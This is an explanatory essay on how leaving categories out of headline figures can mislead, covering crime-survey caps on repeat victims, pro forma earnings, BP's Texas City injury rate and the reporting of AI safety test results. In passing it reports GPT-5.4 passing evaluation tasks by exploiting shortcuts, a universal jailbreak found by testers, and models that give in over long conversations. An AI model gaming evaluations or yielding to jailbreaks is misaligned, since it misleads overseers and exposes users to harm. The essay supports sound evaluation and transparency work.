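If the limit had removed the same share of violence every year, it would not have affected the trend. Walby, Towers and Francis (2016), in *Is violent crime increasing or decreasing*, tested whether it did, using survey data from 1994 to 2013/14. They fitted a trend that could change direction once, at whatever date best matched the data, and compared the results with and without the limit. The table shows the yearly change in the crime rate over the most recent part of each trend, with the year of any change in trend in brackets.

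| Violent crime | Every reported incident | No more than five per series |
|---|---|---|
| All | +4.7% (from 2008) | −5.1% |
| Against women | +13.8% (from 2009) | −3.4% (from 2003) |
| Against men | −2.7% (from 2004) | −5.4% (from 1996) |
| Domestic, against women | +17.9% (from 2009) | −3.7%, not significant (from 2005) |
| By strangers | −2.4% | −2.9% |

With the five-incident limit applied, the figures showed violent crime still falling, but removing the limit showed that the fall had stopped in the autumn of 2008 and a rise had begun, mostly in violence against women. The number of female victims kept falling, so the most likely explanation is that a small group of women were being attacked more often. The limit largely hides such a change, because a woman attacked ten times one year and forty times the next adds five incidents to the count in both years.

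Walby and colleagues accepted that the uncapped yearly figures were too erratic to publish as a trend. On their measure of volatility, all violent crime scored about 21,600 with the cap and 81,400 without it, while domestic violence scored 8,300 and 80,900. They averaged each year with the years before and after, which reduced the uncapped scores to 10,700 and 9,900. This comparison makes their method look somewhat better than it is, because they didn't average the capped figures too. A three-year average is also slow to show a change, but it keeps the most frequently attacked people in the total.

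The evidence for a rise is weaker than the table suggests because it covers only about five years and depends on very few respondents. Interviewers entered code 97 when someone reported more than 96 incidents or too many to count, and Walby and colleagues counted each of these series as 60 incidents. The 2012/13 data had only about eleven series coded 97, but with average weights they would add some 850,000 incidents to that year's national estimate before any averaging.

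Sixty may also be far too many. From 2015/16, interviewers could choose a separate code for "more than 95", but over two years they used it in only 3 of 16 possible cases. Some told the ONS that they had entered 97 when a respondent couldn't decide between, say, 10 and 12.

However, people with long series appeared in every year that Walby and colleagues examined. Between 3.5% and 6.6% of each year's forms describing violent crimes reported more than five incidents. Their finding about the level of violence is therefore much firmer than their finding about whether it was rising or falling.

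### A higher limit

In 2016 the ONS asked users of its statistics about the limit of five. According to its summary of the replies, most wanted the limit changed because it masked repeated abuse, and some wanted no limit at all. The ONS set a separate limit for each type of crime, high enough to cover 98% of series over the latest three years of data and never lower than five. Longer series still count, but only up to the limit. The ONS chose this method over averaging across several years.

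The new figures appeared in January 2019, with the old ones revised back to 1981. For violence, the new limit has varied between 9 and 20. The ONS found that the change raised estimates of total crime by an average of 2.8% a year and left the long-term trend almost identical. Estimates of violence rose by between 6% and 32%, depending on the year. The biggest increase was for the year to March 2015, when the survey had recorded unusually high levels of repeated violence and the old limit had therefore removed the most.

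The ONS also published uncapped estimates separately, with a warning about their volatility. It said that if it had made them the main series, it might have reported rises and falls in violence of 30% to 40% that weren't statistically significant, which would also have misled people.

Changing the limit can by itself affect the trend. Between the years to March 2015 and March 2016, the limit for violence fell from 20 to 14. Violence without injury fell by 6% under the new method but rose by 9% under the old one, though neither change was significant. The ONS thinks the new series correctly reflects a drop in repeat attacks, but the fall could equally be due to which few people happened to be in the sample.

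Towers, Walby and Francis (2016), in *Consultation on high frequency repeat victims in the Crime Survey*, had objected that the proposal only moved the limit, and that any limit biases the results. They were largely right that women would still be undercounted. In the year to March 2017, women experienced 84% of domestic violence incidents in the uncapped data, but 74% under the old limit and 76% under the new one. The ONS had calculated that a limit based on domestic violence alone would typically be between 15 and 30. It chose one limit for all violence, partly so that different breakdowns would add up to the same total and partly because this added less volatility.

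The dispute continues in *Re-sexing violent crime* (Walby, Francis and Phoenix, 2026), which estimates that the newer limit leaves out 39% of violence against women and 26% of violence against men. For serious domestic violence, its estimates are 59% for women and 5% for men. The study covers 2001/02 to 2019/20, according to Lancaster University's *Sex bias against women found in Government violence statistics*, and again recommends moving averages.

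The limit can also obscure men's experience. At a 2019 debate described in the Royal Statistical Society's *Social Statistics Section meeting*, the criminologist Andromachi Tseloni showed that removing the limit of five significantly changed the trend in violence by strangers against men.

Another important figure leaves out repeat attacks entirely. The British government has promised to halve violence against women and girls within a decade, and its headline measure is the share of people who experienced domestic abuse, sexual assault or stalking in the past year. This in effect limits the count to one per victim. If a man who attacked his partner fifty times last year attacks her ten times this year, the measure stays the same.

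Writing for the statistics regulator, Humpherson (2026) defended the choice in *ONS's combined measure of domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking*. The measure uses answers that people enter privately, whereas the count of incidents comes from face-to-face interviews, in which many victims don't report what happened to them. The ONS found that only 12% of people aged 16 to 59 who privately reported being a victim of force in the year to March 2018 also reported domestic violence to the interviewer, although the two definitions differ a little. Removing the limit would not add the other 88% to the count. Humpherson agreed that both kinds of measure are important, and criticised the government for not explaining why its headline figure leaves out offences such as sexual harassment.

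### Expenses that companies call one-off

Many companies publish two profit figures. One follows official accounting rules. The other, often called pro forma earnings, leaves out expenses that managers consider non-recurring, not paid in cash or otherwise unimportant to the company's future. Managers defend this second figure much as economists defend core inflation. They argue that the cost of closing a factory this year does little to predict next year's profit, so leaving it out gives investors a clearer view of the company's "core earnings".

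A 2002 study by Bradshaw and Sloan gives some support for this. It found that share prices follow the adjusted figures more closely than the official ones. But that shows only which figures investors pay attention to, and investors can be wrong.

Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman (2003), in *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings*, used a more direct test, which was to see whether the excluded expenses help to predict how much cash a company generates later. In simplified form, the test looks like this:

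later cash flow = a + b × pro forma earnings + c × excluded expenses

If the expenses are irrelevant to the future, c should be about zero. Two companies with pro forma earnings of $130 million should then have the same prospects, even if one excluded $30 million of expenses and the other excluded nothing. If c is negative, the company that excluded more will tend to generate less cash.

Doyle and colleagues found that larger exclusions predicted lower cash flows, and called the excluded expenses "far from unimportant". Later share returns suggested that investors had not fully allowed for this when the companies announced their results. If so, share prices tracked adjusted earnings closely partly because investors accepted the exclusions too readily.

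Accounting researchers have generally worried less about excluding "special items", such as the cost of closing a factory, than about excluding expenses that come back every year, such as paying employees in shares. But the label doesn't guarantee that an exclusion is safe, because a company can classify ordinary running costs as special items.

Pay in shares is a good test of motives because managers and stock analysts each decide whether to leave it out of earnings. Barth, Gow and Taylor (2012), in *Why Do Pro Forma and Street Earnings not Reflect Changes in GAAP*, studied both decisions after US accounting rules began to require companies to count it as an expense. They found that managers excluded it mainly out of opportunism, while analysts did so mainly because it helped with prediction. This partly contradicts the idea that leaving out a recurring expense must make a figure less useful.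 The expense is still real, though, because paying staff in new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

*On the Informativeness of Unexpected Exclusions from Street Earnings* also finds that earnings are easier to forecast when exclusions that differ from analysts' expectations are separated from the expected ones. Companies were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts through exclusions that analysts had expected but misjudged in size than through ones nobody had forecast. An investor who looked only for new kinds of exclusion would therefore miss many of these cases.

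The size of an exclusion isn't a reliable guide to its quality either. *A Rating System to Evaluate Non-GAAP Exclusions* found that its measure of quality did not simply reflect how much a company left out. A company can exclude a large one-off item, or a small routine cost that it leaves out every year.

All of this research depends on having both figures. US law requires a company that publishes adjusted earnings to also present the closest official figure and show how it got from one to the other.

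### BP's injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

BP had judged safety at the refinery largely by its personal injury rate, which covers accidents such as falls, cuts and burns. BP needed different measurements to reveal the risk of a major explosion, because putting an excluded category back into the injury rate would not have revealed it.

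It was sensible to track injuries because they matter in their own right, companies record them in a standard way, and there are enough of them to show a trend. Major accidents are too rare to show one. Suppose a refinery's chance of a major accident doubles from 1 in 30 a year to 1 in 15. Its chance of going ten years without one falls from 71% to 50%, so a decade without a major accident is very weak evidence that the risk hasn't doubled.

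After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that personal safety had improved, but that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was also managing process safety, which means controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, similarly found that March that process safety at Texas City had deteriorated while injury rates were improving. The site's bonus scheme also depended partly on the injury rate, which gave managers a reason to concentrate on it.

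There were warnings in records that the injury rate didn't use. The Board found eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004. In six of them, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited. An injury rate doesn't include such a cloud if it hurts nobody. In 2010, on the Board's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for process safety indicators, which counts significant leaks even if nobody is hurt.

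### What made the missing part informative

In the crime survey and the earnings studies, the excluded items recurred. Long series of attacks appeared in the survey every year, even though it interviewed different people, and companies had weaker cash flows after expenses they had called unimportant. A true one-off, such as the cost of closing a single factory, wouldn't recur, so it is much safer to leave out.

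The limit also affected some crimes more than others. Violence is only about a fifth to a quarter of the crime the survey measures, so the trend in total crime was almost the same with either limit. But the limit removed a large part of the domestic violence against women that the survey was meant to measure. An exclusion can therefore barely change the overall figure and still badly misrepresent one group.

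At Texas City, the counted and uncounted risks had different causes. Handrails and protective gloves prevent injuries but don't stop a tower from overfilling. The number of people attacked and the number of attacks per victim can also change independently, as they seem to have done in England and Wales after 2008. The counted part is a better stand-in for the uncounted part when the same cause drives both. For example, core inflation was a better stand-in for food inflation once wages and rents made up most of the grocery bill.

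Leaving items out can distort a figure even when nobody has a bad motive. Managers who left out pay in shares often stood to gain, but the ONS had no obvious interest in undercounting violence against women, and it did so for over thirty years because of its limit.

An AI developer could check for the same recurrence in results it already has. If high violation rates in an excluded category tend to persist from one release to the next, on the same test and with the same grader, they are probably not due to chance.

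## What should a safety report publish instead?

US companies that publish an adjusted profit figure have to print the official one beside it. An AI developer could likewise print its headline figure beside its core one. It could also summarise its results in several other ways, and different summaries can lead readers to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 prompts in each of five harm categories. It finds responses in the privacy category hard to grade and wants to leave that category out. In the invented results below, ± gives the 95% margin of error for each change, and the last column shows how many of every 10,000 requests from real users fall into each category.

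| Harm category | Old version | New version | Change (points) | Requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 5.0% | −3.0 ± 2.2 | 600 |
| Fraud | 4.0% | 3.0% | −1.0 ± 1.6 | 100 |
| Violence | 3.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 ± 1.4 | 80 |
| Self-harm | 1.0% | 3.0% | +2.0 ± 1.2 | 5 |
| Privacy | 4.0% | 9.0% | +5.0 ± 2.1 | 100 |

Here are seven summaries of these results. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five rates.

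| Summary | Old version | New version | The new version looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 4.0% | 4.4% | Slightly worse |
| Core figure, without privacy | 4.0% | 3.25% | Better |
| Worst category | 8.0% | 9.0% | Worse |
| Weighted by requests | 6.6% | 4.9% | Better |
| Weighted by requests and severity | 105 points | 113 points | Worse |
| Median category | 4.0% | 3.0% | Better |
| Trimmed mean | 3.7% | 3.7% | The same |

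### Two averages or five rows

With the headline and core figures side by side, readers can tell that the model improved only if they ignore privacy. They can also work out the missing rate by rearranging the formula that links the two figures:

X = (H − (1 − w)C) / w = (4.4 − 0.8 × 3.25) / 0.2 = 9.0%

If the developer leaves out several categories, this gives only their average, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

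Neither average is conclusive, though. The headline figure rose by 0.4 points and the core figure fell by 0.75, but both have a margin of error of about 0.8. Averaging obscures much clearer changes in three categories. Results improved for sexual content and got worse for self-harm and privacy, all by more than chance would easily explain.

The full table is therefore the best thing to publish, but most readers will also want a one-sentence summary, and somebody has to choose which rows it mentions. Always reporting the worst category takes that choice away from the developer, but the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If twelve categories all had a true rate of 5% and the tester used 200 prompts for each, the worst measured rate would average about 7.5%. Readers would also miss changes in other categories. In the example, the worst category is privacy, so the summary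 would leave out the tripling of self-harm violations. A better rule would be to name every category that got worse by more than its margin of error.

None of these figures would show whether the new version refuses too many harmless requests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes one remedy. The NESSiE benchmark gives credit only if a model both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information in a matching task, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The joint score can't replace the two separate ones, because a model that does each part correctly 90% of the time could have a joint score anywhere from 80% to 90%.

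### Counting harms by how often people ask

When the developer weights each category by the number of requests, the overall violation rate falls by a quarter. About two thirds of the requests in the table concern sexual content, where the model improved. Only five in 10,000 concern self-harm, so the rise in violations there barely affects the overall rate.

Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of weighting alongside raw rates. They took models' refusal rates from a public benchmark and combined them with the share of each kind of request in WildChat, the collection of real conversations:

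expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of the benchmark's prompts about sexual content (80.6%) and about violence and extremism (84.8%). However, sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries, compared with 0.79% for violence and extremism. If the model refused real queries at its benchmark rates, the sexual content queries it failed to refuse would make up about 1.15% of all queries, compared with about 0.12% for violence and extremism, roughly a tenfold difference.

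Expected frequency is useful to a company that wants to know what its users will mostly encounter, but it can make a terrible result look trivial. DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, refused only 28% of the self-harm prompts. But self-harm is so rare in WildChat that the expected frequency is only 0.036%, about a thirtieth of Haiku's figure for sexual content. Ranking risks by frequency would put this failure near the bottom of the list.

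Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat isn't a representative sample and that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a common nuisance. They intend the weighting to show rough magnitudes.

A harm estimate that accounts for frequency can also reflect a company's popularity. In a small test of mental health conversations with US teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm in scenarios about suicide attempts was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that ChatGPT has 59% of these users and Claude 3%. A public health official would want to know the total potential harm, but it wouldn't help a parent decide which chatbot is safer.

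### How much worse is one harm than another?

A report could correct for this by also weighting harms by severity. In the example, suppose an explicit story counts as 1 point, a violation involving fraud, violence or privacy as 5, and a harmful response about self-harm as 100. The total over 10,000 requests then rises from 105 points to 113.

That result depends heavily on the 100 points assigned to a self-harm violation. With the other weights unchanged, the total rises if a self-harm violation counts for more than 20 points and falls if it counts for less. A developer could publish this break-even value and let readers decide whether their own weight would be higher or lower. Most people would probably say that encouraging a suicidal person is more than twenty times as bad as an unwanted explicit story, but they might find it hard to agree on a number.

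Severity weights often lack a principled justification. Of the 36 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review that distinguish levels of harm, only 14 give one. For their own test with teenagers, they asked experts how to turn a four-level clinical scale into weights, and arrived at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Equal spacing would have given the second level a weight of one third instead of one tenth.

Money can serve as a common scale for some harms. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users and about 3.65 million queries a year. They assumed that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to trick the model, 0.6% of those attempts succeed, 0.2% of the successes lead to a legal claim, and a typical award is $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they report as "on the order of" $10,000.

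The average award is probably a better figure to use than the typical one. Awards in the data range from a few hundred dollars to millions, and the few huge ones raise the average far above the typical award. If awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the average is about 13 times the typical award and the yearly cost is nearer $180,000. Most of the expected loss then comes from rare, very large cases. The same could easily be true of other harms, which is the best reason to include a category even when violations in it are rare.

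### Why trimming suits prices better

In the example, the median category improved and the trimmed mean didn't change, even though privacy violations more than doubled. Both figures would have been the same if the privacy violation rate had reached 90% instead of 9%. If the developer trimmed the changes instead of the rates, as the Dallas Fed does with prices, it would discard the 5-point rise in privacy violations along with the 3-point fall in sexual content, and again report no change.

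A central bank wants to know how fast prices in general are rising, and it can't do much about a shortage of eggs. But a developer can retrain a model that has started leaking people's addresses, so an extreme rise in one violation rate may be the most important result.

Trimming makes more sense within a single category of harm, where extreme values may come from how the harm was measured. For example, if several automated graders judge the same answers, using the median keeps one grader that flags nearly everything from skewing the result, without leaving out any kind of harm.

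### Harms that aren't in the table

Even a complete table covers only the risks that somebody thought to test. In Yu and colleagues' review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only risks their designers specified in advance, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for instance by having a program rewrite prompts until one succeeds. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and say the counts are indicative.

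The 79% of benchmarks that reduce safety to pass or fail don't record how bad each failure was, which makes it hard to add severity weights later. And 68% test only a single exchange, so they can't detect a model that behaves well at first but gives in after twenty messages.

A developer can list the harms it knows it didn't test, though not the ones nobody has imagined. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include such a list. The list should also cover untested conditions, such as languages. Solanke found that 165 of the 195 benchmarks in the catalogue are in English only, and a buyer in Brazil would want to know if a developer had relied on those.

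### How to leave a category out

If a developer still has a good reason to publish a core figure, it should name the categories it excludes, and the reason for each, before it runs the test, so that it can't choose them based on the results.

The reason for leaving out a harm should be specific enough for evidence to refute it. "Privacy is noisy" is too vague, but the developer can check a claim such as "privacy results for the same model vary by more than three points between tests of 1,000 prompts." If the results turn out to vary by one point, privacy goes back into the core figure.

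The developer should also keep publishing the excluded results in the same place each time. For example, METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's results at first implied a length of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. With both numbers, readers can see how much the exclusion changes the estimate. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified and why.

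Every exclusion needs a scheduled review, because if an excluded category drifts away from the others, the core figure becomes more misleading with each release. It is better to schedule the review after a set number of releases than after a set time. Google published three model cards within about six weeks in summer 2026, and an annual review would have come far too late.

Finally, the developer should publish the formula for its score. Solanke found three benchmarks that report a "safety score" or "safe score". One measures whether a model leaks forbidden information, another averages several aspects of safety with equal weight, and the third applies medical weights. Solanke proposes a standard register in which benchmark designers would record what each measure counts, who judges it and how it combines the results.

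### Joining the old test to the new one

When a developer changes its test, it can preserve the trend by running the old and new tests on the same model. Suppose it switches to harder prompts after version C:

| Version | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | – |
| B | 5.0% | – |
| C | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| D | – | 9.0% |

C's violation rate is 2.5 times as high on the new test as on the old one, so D, which scored 9% on the new test, would have scored about 9.0 / 2.5 = 3.6% on the old one. The joined series is 6.0%, 5.0%, 4.0%, 3.6%. Without the second result for C, the violation rate would seem to have more than doubled, from 4% to 9%.

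The developer could instead subtract the 6-point gap between C's two results, which would give D a rate of 3.0%. Dividing is usually safer, because subtraction can produce a negative rate. A later version that scored 5% on the new test would get an estimated rate of −1% on the old one.

Joining the series adds error. If each result comes from a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 1.5 points for D's 3.6%, compared with 1.2 for C's 4.0%. Another change of test would add more error. Comparing C and D on the new test alone avoids this added error, although the fall from 10% to 9% could easily be due to chance.

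The method also assumes that the new test is harder by the same factor for every version. Running version B on the new test would check this. If B scored about 12.5%, the ratio would again be 2.5, which would support the join. If B scored 8%, it would be worse than C on the old test but better on the new one. Unless that was chance, the two tests would be measuring different things, and no ratio could join them. The developer should then start a new series and say so.

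It should also join each category separately, since a revision might make the privacy prompts much harder and leave the fraud prompts alone.

METR did something similar when it expanded its set of tasks and switched testing software. It announced the change and retested models under the new setup. A developer can do this only if it keeps its old tests working, and Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

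### Cost, noise and attackers

Testing every category properly is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, a tester needs roughly 1,900 prompts per category for each version, or about 45,000 responses for twelve categories and two versions. Automated graders can handle that many, but tests that need biologists or hundreds of volunteers cost far more. The expense is a reason to run some tests less often, but a developer should still publish the results it already has, since adding a row to a table takes almost no work.

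A more serious worry is that publishing every row will produce false alarms. If a tester compares two identical models in twelve categories, there is a 46% chance that at least one change will fall outside its 95% margin of error, and journalists would notice that change. The usual solution is to widen the margins. With twelve categories, using 2.9 standard errors instead of about 2 reduces the chance of any false alarm to 5%. With five categories, 2.6 is enough, and all three clear changes in the example still fall outside their margins.

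Detailed results could also help attackers by showing them where a model is weak, but the danger depends on what the developer publishes. A violation rate for fraud is little help to them, because anyone can try a few requests and find out roughly what a chatbot refuses. Attackers would gain much more from the wording of a successful attack. In its playbook, OpenAI discusses a "universal jailbreak" that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5, a single attack that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. The company describes in general terms how the testers built the attack but doesn't publish it.

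For some tests, even the score may be too dangerous to publish. A precise account of which steps a model can and can't help with in making a pathogen would be useful to people trying to make one. The developer can give the full results to a regulator or an outside auditor and tell the public only that the test took place, who saw the results and whether they got worse. It should decide in advance to withhold the numbers for that category every time. If it withholds them only in bad years, readers will learn to assume, usually correctly, that missing numbers are bad ones.

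### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and neither Meta nor Alibaba is on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

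The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of that part of the code, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore still has to assess manipulation for the EU, although it no longer tracks persuasion in its own framework.

They must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including privacy, discrimination and public mental health. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU market. A developer could plausibly conclude that its model's ordinary privacy violations don't qualify, since they occur with older models too.

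For the risks that do qualify, the code requires the developer to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and to give the EU's AI Office all test results relevant to understanding the risk. The developer must include at least five random examples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

The public sees much less of a safety report than the AI Office does. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Commission, requires developers to give the AI Office the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If a developer updates the report, it has to explain how and why. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its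 safeguards, and the measure on public summaries doesn't require it to explain what it removed. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

California's SB 53 is stricter about explaining redactions but covers fewer harms. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results for each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

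Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice to thousands of suicidal people, one at a time, would not meet the definition. A report under the law would not have to include any of the five rows in the invented table.

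The duty to explain redactions also doesn't apply to tests the developer never ran or never included in its framework. Two other provisions partly fill that gap. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it couldn't quietly stop assessing cyberattacks. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. By January 2027, a state department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers, but that review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

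New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Voluntary reporting standards call for more detail about each test but are weaker on omissions. In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report the purpose of a test, the exact system they tested, the budget and their checks on validity, where security and confidentiality allow. The budget matters because a margin of error doesn't reflect how hard the testers tried. In one set of cyberattack tests, a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59%. The playbook's list doesn't include the harms that the evaluator left out. Yu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers does, but it is also voluntary.

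Outsiders also have little power to check what a developer leaves out. California has passed a law creating government-approved auditors, but AI developers don't have to use them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026, the state's governor asked officials for recommendations by 16 November on making independent verification mandatory.
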